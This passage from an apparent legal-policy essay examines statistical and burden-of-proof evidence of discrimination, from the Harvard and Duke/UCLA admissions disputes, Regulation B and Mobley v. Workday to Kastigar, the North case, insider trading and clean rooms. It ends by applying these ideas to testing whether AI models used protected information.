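The Court remarked that a difference of more than two or three standard deviations would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random. The difference here was 29 standard deviations, so chance is not a serious explanation. The calculation does not rule out every other explanation, such as a difference in how many people in each group were eligible to serve, but the state had offered no adequate evidence of one.

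In cases about pay or admissions, where people's qualifications differ, experts usually fit a regression to estimate how outcomes differ between groups among people who match on a list of other factors. The list is never complete, but the Supreme Court held in *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986) that a regression can still be evidence when it leaves out some factors, although the omissions may make it less convincing.

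Even a good regression describes an average over many cases, so it can't show by itself why one case was decided as it was. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases. After allowing for many other factors, the study found that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white. The Supreme Court assumed that the study was valid but held that it did not prove discrimination in his own case. McCleskey could not rerun his jury's decision with a victim of a different race. If a deterministic model refuses an applicant, someone with access to the model could run the application again with only the protected attribute changed and see whether the decision changes.

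### Two regressions on Harvard's applicants

The best-known dispute over such statistics arose when a group called Students for Fair Admissions sued Harvard. It claimed, among other things, that Harvard penalised Asian American applicants compared with white ones. The economist Peter Arcidiacono analysed six years of applicant records for the plaintiffs, and David Card, another economist, analysed the same records for Harvard. They reached opposite conclusions because they made different choices:

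| Choice | Arcidiacono | Card |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited athletes, children of alumni and staff, and others of special interest to the university | left out | included |
| Harvard's "personal rating" of traits such as courage and kindness | left out | included |
| Parents' occupations | left out | included |
| Admissions years | combined | analysed separately |
| Effect of being Asian American instead of white | a significant penalty | no significant effect |

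To illustrate the penalty, Arcidiacono estimated that an Asian American man with a 25% chance of admission would have had a 35% chance if he had been white.

The hardest choice to settle was whether the regression should include the personal rating, which was lower on average for Asian American applicants. If Harvard's staff marked them down because of race, including the rating hides the discrimination. If the ratings reflected real differences in essays and recommendations, leaving it out shows a penalty that doesn't exist. More data of the same kind would not help, since the two experts disagreed about what produced the ratings. Dutta and colleagues' proof about exempt features concerns the same problem.

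The trial judge found no intentional discrimination against Asian Americans, and an appeals court agreed. Harvard openly considered race to admit a diverse class, and the Supreme Court held in 2023 that this was unlawful. That ruling did not depend on which regression was right. Universities may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life, as long as they judge the individual's character or abilities and don't use the essay to consider race indirectly.

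### The findings on Duke and UCLA

Since that ruling, universities have said they no longer consider race, so whether they use it has become a disputed question of fact. In 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the law schools at Duke University and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had discriminated against white and Asian applicants to their 2023, 2024 and 2025 classes. These are findings from the department's investigations, not court judgments.

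The evidence on Duke appears in the Justice Department's *United States' April 18, 2025 Title VI Inquiry Findings* (2026), a letter to the university's lawyer. The department had internal emails and memos as well as a record for each applicant. It compared median scores on the LSAT, the standard law school admission test:

| Applicants | 2024 median | 2025 median |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted, Black | 164 | 166 |
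| Admitted, Hispanic | 170 | 171 |
| Admitted, white | 172 | 173 |
| Admitted, Asian | 173 | 173 |
| Rejected, white | 167 | 168 |
| Rejected, Asian | 168 | 169 |

The department also fitted models that accounted for LSAT score, undergraduate grades and race. For 2025, it estimated that a Black applicant was about 3.5 times as likely to be admitted as an Asian applicant with similar academic credentials. The preferences were larger before the Supreme Court's ruling.

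The documents support an inference about motive. In late 2023, the law school pledged internally to "work even harder" to recruit and admit a racially diverse class, and in 2024 its admissions dean reported how many Black, Latino and Asian American students had enrolled. Duke's published policy is that reviewers do not see applicants' racial data. The department replied that essay prompts and tags, such as one for applicants who were the first in their family to attend university, acted as proxies for race. But the same documents record an aim to develop "effective race-neutral admissions policies". A school that wants a diverse class could change individual decisions because of race, or it could recruit more widely.

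Duke said it was studying the letter and intended to comply with the law in a way that suited its academic mission, which is the only reply ABC News reported in *Justice Department says Duke Law School illegally considered race in admissions* (2026).

The Justice Department (2026) announced that UCLA's law school had rejected white and Asian applicants with the same LSAT scores as Black and Hispanic applicants it admitted. In 2024 and 2025 combined, the median score of admitted Black applicants was no higher than the 10th percentile of admitted white applicants. The department also alleged that the school designed its essay prompts to get applicants to reveal their race, and that staff at recruitment events told prospective applicants how to do so.

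The law school replied that it considers each applicant's achievements and experiences in a merit-based review and that it was confident in its process (Hollingsworth, 2026, *Justice Department finds UCLA law school illegally used race in admissions*). Long before the Supreme Court banned affirmative action, California banned it at its public institutions through a 1996 ballot measure (Daily Bruin, 2026, *DOJ accuses UCLA School of Law of racially discriminating in admissions processes*). The Justice Department said it would sue if the university did not comply.

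A similar dispute over UCLA's medical school is already in court. In December 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California let part of a private lawsuit go ahead (*Order on Motion to Dismiss*, 2025), and the federal government later joined the case. The Regents of the University of California describe a holistic, race-neutral review of more than ten thousand applications for about 175 places (*Notice of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff-Intervenor's Amended Complaint-in-Intervention*, 2026). In that motion, they contest the government's attempt to recover grant money and leave the evidence about admissions for later.

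### What a gap in outcomes can show

*Obscuring Asian Penalty with Illusions of Black Bonus* argues that different average scores among admitted students do not prove that a school applied different standards. Suppose a school admits everyone who scores at least 165. Half of the qualifying applicants from group 0 score 166 and half score 174. In group 1, three-quarters score 166 and a quarter score 174. The admitted students average 170 in group 0 and 168 in group 1, although everyone faced the same cutoff.

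The UCLA comparison of equal scores is also weak evidence by itself. Any school that considers more than test scores will reject some people whose scores match those of people it admits, and this will happen within each racial group too. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the rejected applicants would have been admitted if they had been Black or Hispanic.

A single LSAT cutoff cannot explain Duke's figures, because the typical rejected white or Asian applicant outscored the typical admitted Black applicant. Duke must therefore have given weight to something besides the LSAT, which could have been race or something that the department's models left out.

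In a simple linear regression, leaving out a factor has this effect:

estimated gap = real effect of group + (effect of the omitted factor × difference in that factor between groups)

Omitting a factor from a regression can make it look as if a school used group when it didn't, or hide that it did. The size of the error depends on how much the groups differ on that factor, on average, among applicants who match on the factors the regression includes. Suppose a school ignores group, and each extra point on its essay rating raises an applicant's chance of admission by 10 percentage points. If applicants from group 1 have essay ratings that average 0.8 points higher than those of applicants from group 0 with the same test scores and grades, a regression without the essay ratings will show an 8-point preference for group 1. If the school then starts taking 8 percentage points off the chances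 of everyone in group 1, the same regression will show no gap.

The size of a gap limits which explanations are possible. A single yes-or-no factor could explain all of Duke's 3.5-fold ratio only if it multiplied an applicant's chances by at least 3.5 and was at least 3.5 times as common among Black applicants as among Asian applicants with similar credentials. Even a factor that exceeds both minimums can fall short. For example, a factor that made admission six times as likely, and that 60% of one group and 10% of the other had, would produce a ratio of only (0.4 + 0.6 × 6) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 6), or about 2.7. Several factors together could produce a larger ratio, but a small oversight in the models could not explain the result.

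The department asserts that the preferences persisted after Duke gave more weight to background factors, and that race-neutral considerations can't explain them. But the department gives no estimate in its letter that controls for those factors. Producing one would raise the same dispute as Harvard's personal rating did. The model should include first-generation status if it is a legitimate consideration, but if Duke adopted it to favour Black and Hispanic applicants, as the department alleges, including it would hide the effect that the department wants to measure.

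### Proxies and the new credit rule

Motive is now the deciding question in lending law too. Since 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had recognised the effects test, the credit version of disparate impact. Under that test, a lender whose neutral practice disadvantaged a protected group more than others had to show that the practice met a legitimate business need, and that less unequal means could not reasonably meet it as well. On 22 April 2026, the CFPB published an amendment that replaced this provision with a statement that the Act does not provide for an effects test. The amendment took effect on 21 July.

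Model B remains unlawful, because using group directly is disparate treatment. Model C is now unlawful only if someone used postcode as a proxy in order to favour or disfavour a group. Under the effects test, its unequal approval rates would have been enough to require a justification from the lender. If postcode did not predict repayment, the lender would have had no justification, and it could have switched to model A.

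A lender that chose postcode to disguise model B's decisions is still breaking the law, but someone has to prove that intent. If an automatic training procedure selected postcode because it fitted old decisions, there may be no intent to prove. In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), the Supreme Court listed evidence from which courts can infer a hidden purpose in government decisions, including the sequence of events, departures from normal procedure and statements by the people involved. For a model, the equivalent evidence would be emails, rejected versions and the results of any fairness tests. Unfortunately, this gives lenders a reason not to run fairness tests, since it is hard to show that a lender chose a proxy deliberately if it never looked for one.

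The CFPB justified the change mainly by saying that the regulation had to match the wording of the statute. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, disputes this in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. It notes that for fifty years regulators and courts had read the Act as covering disparate impact, and that Congress amended the Act several times without objecting to that reading. The Act also bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected attributes, and Congress modelled that ban on the approach in *Griggs*. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to have the rule set aside, arguing among other things that the CFPB did not respond adequately to the more than 60,000 comments it received. NCLC notes that a court could also reject the CFPB's reading of the Act in an ordinary credit case.

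In the meantime, lenders may still be liable for disparate impact under state lending laws and the federal Fair Housing Act, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary for its clients. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, so the change to Regulation B matters most for credit cards, car loans and personal loans in states whose laws don't impose this liability.

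Proving an unequal effect is difficult for these loans because lenders generally may not ask about applicants' race. Sandy and colleagues tried to get around this in a study of credit scores for about 500,000 people in North Carolina by using the racial make-up of each ZIP code in place of each person's race. Courts have not always accepted such evidence. In *Cherry v. Amoco Oil* (1980), the plaintiff plotted credit acceptance rates in Atlanta's ZIP codes against the share of residents who were not white, and the court held that this did not establish even an initial case.

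### Algorithmic hiring in court

In 2023, Derek Mobley filed *Mobley v. Workday*, a closely watched American case about hiring software, alleging that the AI tools Workday supplies to employers had screened him and others out because of age, race and disability. Workday does not employ the people it screens, so the court first had to decide whether discrimination law applied to it. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, the judge accepted that Workday could be its customers' "agent", because it was plausible that they had delegated to it their traditional role of rejecting and advancing candidates.

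In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants over 40 and invite them to join the age claim. She said the critical question was whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on people over 40. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported that she thought evidence common to all the applicants could answer this question, however much weight each employer gave Workday's recommendations.

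Workday then argued that federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate impact claims. Judge Lin rejected this argument on 6 March 2026. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing cautions against reading much into the order, because a court ruling on a motion to dismiss decides only whether the claim would be valid if everything in the complaint were true. In June, the judge also let claims under California law proceed, and by 6 July she had refused Workday permission to appeal early on the age question, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

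None of these rulings decides whether Workday's tools use anyone's age, race or health. HR Dive reports that the plaintiffs also allege proxy use, claiming that the tools took in data such as employment gaps and medical leave, which are commonly correlated with conditions such as cancer and asthma. To win on age, however, the plaintiffs could rely on rejection rates for people over and under 40, and would not have to show what data the tools used. Workday could then defend its tools as a reasonable way to select candidates, without proving that they do not use age.

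## Legal rules for decision-makers who already hold the information

In the United States, a person who claims disparate treatment has to persuade a court that the decision-maker used the protected attribute. Some other areas of law often put the burden on the person who admittedly has information they may not use, such as a prosecutor who has heard a compelled confession or a director who knows that the company may lose its biggest customer. That person has to show that the information played no part in what happened next.

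### Evidence from a "wholly independent" source

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets people refuse to give testimony that would incriminate them. The government can override a refusal by granting immunity. Under a 1970 statute, this immunity bars the government from using the testimony, or anything derived from it, against the witness in a criminal case, but the government may still prosecute the witness with other evidence.

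In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), witnesses had refused to answer a grand jury, the panel that decides whether to bring charges. They argued that the immunity statute protected them too little because prosecutors could follow leads from their testimony and nobody would be able to trace those leads. The Supreme Court upheld the statute but required the government to prove that its evidence came from a legitimate source "wholly independent" of the testimony.

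To meet this requirement, the government has to show where its evidence came from, which documents can establish. Denying that the testimony had any effect is not enough. The Court aimed to leave both sides in substantially the same position as if the witness had stayed silent. Christian and Mazor used a similar baseline when they compared a model's answers with those it gave when race and gender were left out.

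*United States v. First Western State Bank of Minot, North Dakota* (1974) shows what can meet the burden. Six people who testified under immunity to a state grand jury about a bank's political contributions also faced federal charges over those contributions. Federal officials swore that they had never had the transcripts and did not know what was in them, and the FBI had begun collecting evidence five months before the state grand jury met. The trial judge inferred from the many telephone calls between state and federal officials that information must have passed between them. The appeals court reversed because the defendants had no evidence that federal officials had learned what was in the testimony, and the judge had apparently not checked whether the FBI's reports were an independent source.

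The government has a much harder time showing that it did not use immunised testimony if the prosecutor has read it. In *United States v. McDaniel* (1973), a federal prosecutor had read three volumes of a suspect's testimony without knowing that it was immunised. The court did not believe that he could have put it out of his mind while preparing the case, and held that the government had not met its burden of proof.

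Courts disagree about whether the testimony may affect a prosecutor's thinking if it affects nothing else, for instance when the prosecutor decides whether to bring charges or plans a cross-examination. The *McDaniel* court prohibited this, but several others have refused to go so far because such a rule could protect a witness from prosecution as soon as a prosecutor saw the testimony. Similarly, a ban on an AI system using certain information might cover only the final decision on a loan, or also earlier choices, such as which applications to send for extra checks.

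Two justices dissented in *Kastigar* because they doubted that anyone could enforce a ban on use. Thurgood Marshall pointed out that only the prosecution can trace how it found its evidence, so it could meet its burden "by mere assertion" if the witness had no evidence to rebut it. Even an honest prosecutor could not know what hundreds of investigators had done with the testimony. Marshall and William Douglas would have barred any prosecution for the crimes the testimony covered. The bank case partly supports Marshall's concern, since the court relied heavily on sworn denials, but the FBI's earlier reports were evidence that a judge could check.

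### Witnesses who had watched the testimony

In July 1987, Oliver North, a former White House aide, testified to Congress for six days under a grant of immunity. He testified about the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials had secretly sold weapons to Iran and diverted the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. National television carried the testimony live. A separately appointed prosecutor, the Independent Counsel, was already investigating North.

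According to the Office of Independent Counsel's *Political Oversight and the Rule of Law*, the prosecutor's office had prepared for this by recording potential witnesses' statements before the immunised testimony became public, a practice lawyers call "canning". It also shielded its staff from the testimony and told grand jury witnesses to answer only from personal knowledge. In 1989, a jury convicted North on three counts.

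In *United States of America v. Oliver L. North* (1990), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. set aside North's convictions. The prosecutors had avoided North's testimony to Congress, but many of their witnesses had not. Officials at the Justice Department, the CIA and the White House had studied it, some of them to prepare colleagues to testify. Robert McFarlane, a former national security adviser, had testified to Congress before North did, then asked to appear again and changed his account in response to North's. He later became a key witness at North's trial, and nobody had checked how much North's testimony had shaped his.

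The trial judge had accepted that the testimony refreshed some witnesses' memories, but thought this harmless as long as they told the truth. The appeals court replied that *Kastigar* concerns "use," not "truth." It also held that telling witnesses to rely on personal knowledge was not enough, and that the trial judge would have to go through the evidence witness by witness and, if necessary, line by line.

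The prosecutor asked the court to reconsider, arguing that prosecutors who had not been exposed to the testimony must have obtained their evidence independently. The D.C. Circuit's second *North* opinion (1990) rejected this argument because a witness can bring the testimony into a trial without the prosecutor's help. The court said that prosecutors could try to prove non-use even if they had not recorded witnesses' accounts before the exposure. But if witnesses could not tell how much the exposure had affected them, this would count against the prosecution. The Independent Counsel decided that these requirements were too difficult and burdensome to meet, and the case against North ended.

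Prosecutors then called North as a witness against John Poindexter, his former superior, who had also given immunised testimony. North said that he could no longer separate what he remembered from what he had heard Poindexter tell Congress. The trial judge let North testify after concluding that he was lying to help Poindexter. The D.C. Circuit reversed the convictions in *United States v. Poindexter* because the prosecution had not proved that North's evidence made no use of Poindexter's immunised testimony. The judge's finding that North had lied about his memory did not prove that his memory was untainted.

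Judge Patricia Wald, who dissented in *North*, noted that North's lawyers had not identified a single instance of tainted testimony. She thought the majority's procedure would make it virtually impossible to try anyone who had testified to Congress under immunity. This is a drawback of requiring someone to prove a negative about other people's memories. A witness who wants to help the defendant can watch the immunised testimony and then claim to be unable to separate it from their own memories.

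### Trading while knowing a secret

American insider trading law has a similar problem with traders' motives. It forbids company insiders from trading on important information that the public does not have, but it is less clear about insiders who have such information and would have made the same trade without it.

Harvey Pegram raised this defence in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Richard F. Adler* (1998), an Eleventh Circuit case. Pegram was a director of Comptronix, an electronics manufacturer. On 14 September 1989, he attended a board meeting where, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the chief executive said the company expected to lose most or all of its orders from its largest customer. Within two weeks, Pegram sold 20,000 shares. The share price fell from $3.63 to $2.63 after the company announced that it expected fewer orders. The SEC calculated that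 he had avoided a loss of $17,625.

Pegram said he had already planned the sale to buy a truck for his son's business. He had asked the company's lawyer for approval on 4 August, and had discussed selling 20,000 shares with his broker on 1 September. He also kept more than 97% of his shares.

The court held that trading while possessing inside information creates a strong inference that the trader used it, which the trader can rebut. It called Pegram's evidence strong but sent the case back for a jury to decide. Even someone who had already planned to sell might sell sooner, or accept a lower price, after hearing bad news. A plan is therefore good evidence of non-use only for the details it fixes.

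Other courts have taken different views. In *United States v. Teicher* (1993), an appeals court in New York favoured a test of knowing possession but did not have to decide the point. *Scienter Potentia Est* (Nelson, 2025) quotes the court's reasoning that information "can not lay idle in the human brain". In *United States v. Smith* (1998), a criminal case, an appeals court in California required the government to prove that the defendant had used the information. A court cannot presume an element of a crime, so the government could not rely on the inference in *Adler* as a formal presumption.

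In 2000, the SEC adopted Rule 10b5-1, under which people trade "on the basis of" inside information if they are aware of it when they trade. One defence covers traders who, before learning the information, had made a binding contract, instructed someone else to trade, or adopted a written plan. The contract, instruction or plan must either fix the amount, price and date of the trades, or a formula for them, or leave the trader no further influence over them. Under amendments adopted in 2022, company directors and officers must wait at least 90 days after adopting a plan before trading under it. Another defence allows a firm, such as a bank, to trade while some of its staff know inside information, if the person who made the decision did not know it and the firm had reasonable barriers to stop it from spreading.

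| Approach | What the authorities must prove | How Pegram could win if he knew the information |
|---|---|---|
| *Teicher* | knowing possession | a separate reason for selling would not help |
| *Adler* | possession, from which the court infers use | by persuading the jury that he would have made the same sale anyway |
| *Smith* | use | if the government fails to prove that the information influenced the sale |
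| Rule 10b5-1 | awareness | by meeting the conditions of a listed defence |

Pegram's conversations with his broker and the company's lawyer would probably not qualify under Rule 10b5-1, even if a jury believed his entire account.

In *The Myriad Ways SEC Rule 10b5-1 Is Invalid*, Horwich argues that the rule goes beyond the statute, which makes it unlawful to "use or employ" a deceptive device. The SEC defended the rule by arguing that a trader who is aware of inside information inevitably uses it. Horwich answers with the SEC's own example of someone who decides on a trade and learns the information before carrying it out. The SEC also intended its list of defences to be exclusive, so traders who can prove in some other way that they did not use the information may still be liable.

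The objection seems right about the meaning of the words, since being aware of information is different from using it. The rule is easier to defend as a response to the difficulty of proving use. Nelson prefers the approach in *Adler*, which presumes use from possession but lets the trader rebut that presumption with any relevant evidence.

### Clean rooms

Copyright law forbids copying someone else's program, but not writing a similar one independently. Direct evidence of copying is rare, so American courts often infer it if the developer had access to the original and the two programs are substantially similar. A company that wants to make a compatible product can prepare for this by using a clean room:

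1. One team studies the original program and writes a specification of what it does.
2. A reviewer, often a lawyer, checks that the specification contains none of the protected code.
3. A second team, whose members have never seen the original code, writes a new program from the specification.
4. The company records everything that passes between the teams.

Phoenix Technologies used this method in the 1980s to make its own version of the start-up software in IBM's personal computers.

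A clean room can also provide evidence after a dispute has begun. In *NEC v. Intel* (1989), an NEC engineer had studied Intel's microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor, before writing NEC's version. For the lawsuit, NEC hired an outside engineer to write another version without access to Intel's. That version also resembled Intel's, and the court treated this as compelling evidence that the similarities came from hardware constraints. NEC had in effect repeated the task without the forbidden information, but with a different engineer.

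### What carries over to AI

These rules exist because nobody can directly observe whether a person used information they had. The law responds by shifting the burden of proof, presuming that people who had access to the information used it, or rewarding people who set up barriers in advance. A lender or an AI developer could copy each of these approaches, but they could also rerun a model without the information, which is impossible with a person.

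If the model can learn an applicant's group only from the form, the lender can delete the group from the form and run the same model again, enough times to account for any randomness in its answers. No comparable test was possible for McFarlane, because he had already heard North testify and could not be returned to his earlier state.

Rerunning the model without the information is harder if the model learned it during training. Deleting an answer key from the prompt does not remove it from the weights, so every copy of the trained model resembles a witness who has already watched the testimony. A copy saved before the model encountered the answer key is the closest counterpart to a canned statement, which is recorded before the witness is exposed to the testimony. But if that copy does worse on the test, it may be because it also missed other training.

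It is also harder to compare runs with and without a piece of information when an AI agent takes many steps. Suppose a trading agent reads a confidential email, searches the news and then sells some shares. The operator can save the search results and replay them in a second run without the email. But if the agent searches for something else, the saved results won't match its query, and a new search may return pages that did not exist during the first run. The comparison then mixes the effect of the email with the effects of other changes.

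A second model that never receives the information could serve as the separate team, but *North* shows that information can still have an indirect influence across such a barrier. Suppose one model reads a loan application, including the applicant's group, and writes a summary for another model that makes the decision. The deciding model corresponds to the shielded prosecutors, and the summary to McFarlane's testimony. The summary might never mention group and yet describe the same income as "steady" for one applicant and "modest" for another. An auditor would have to rerun both models, or give the deciding model a summary written without access to the applicant's group.

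Separate conversations with the same model also share the same weights. A coding model that saw the original program in training could not serve as a clean team, even if its prompt contained only the specification.

An operator could do the equivalent of adopting a prior trading plan by committing cryptographically to a fixed model, prompt and approval threshold before the information arrives. This suits secrets that appear at a particular time. If a trading program's rules and other inputs were all fixed before anyone at the firm knew about a merger, knowledge of the merger cannot have shaped its trades. Commitment is less suitable for protected attributes, because a lender could commit to model B a year in advance and the model would still refuse everyone in group 1. The commitment would show only that the lender did not invent the rule for a particular applicant.

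*Kastigar*'s test has a similar limit. It bans information from a particular source, so a prosecutor may use the same fact if it comes from somewhere else. This works for privileged documents, where a lawyer may learn a fact from a public record even if it also appears in a confidential letter. But a ban on using race covers the fact itself, whatever its source. A lender that inferred an applicant's race from a postcode would have an independent source and could truthfully say that it had never looked at the race field, but it still may not use the information.

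When an operator chose to give a model information, it seems reasonable to start by presuming that the model used it. The court in *Adler* relied partly on the fact that traders know their own motives better than the SEC does. Similarly, an operator is better placed than an outsider to explain its system, as in the Danfoss pay case. The presumption should not extend to everything a model could infer, because it would then cover nearly every model that reads a CV.

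Marshall's objection still applies if only the operator runs the test and reports the result, so someone else needs enough access to repeat it. With that access, there is less reason to copy Rule 10b5-1's exclusive list of defences. A lender that had set up no barrier in advance could still directly compare its decisions with and without the information, and barring that comparison would exclude better evidence than a human trader can usually offer.
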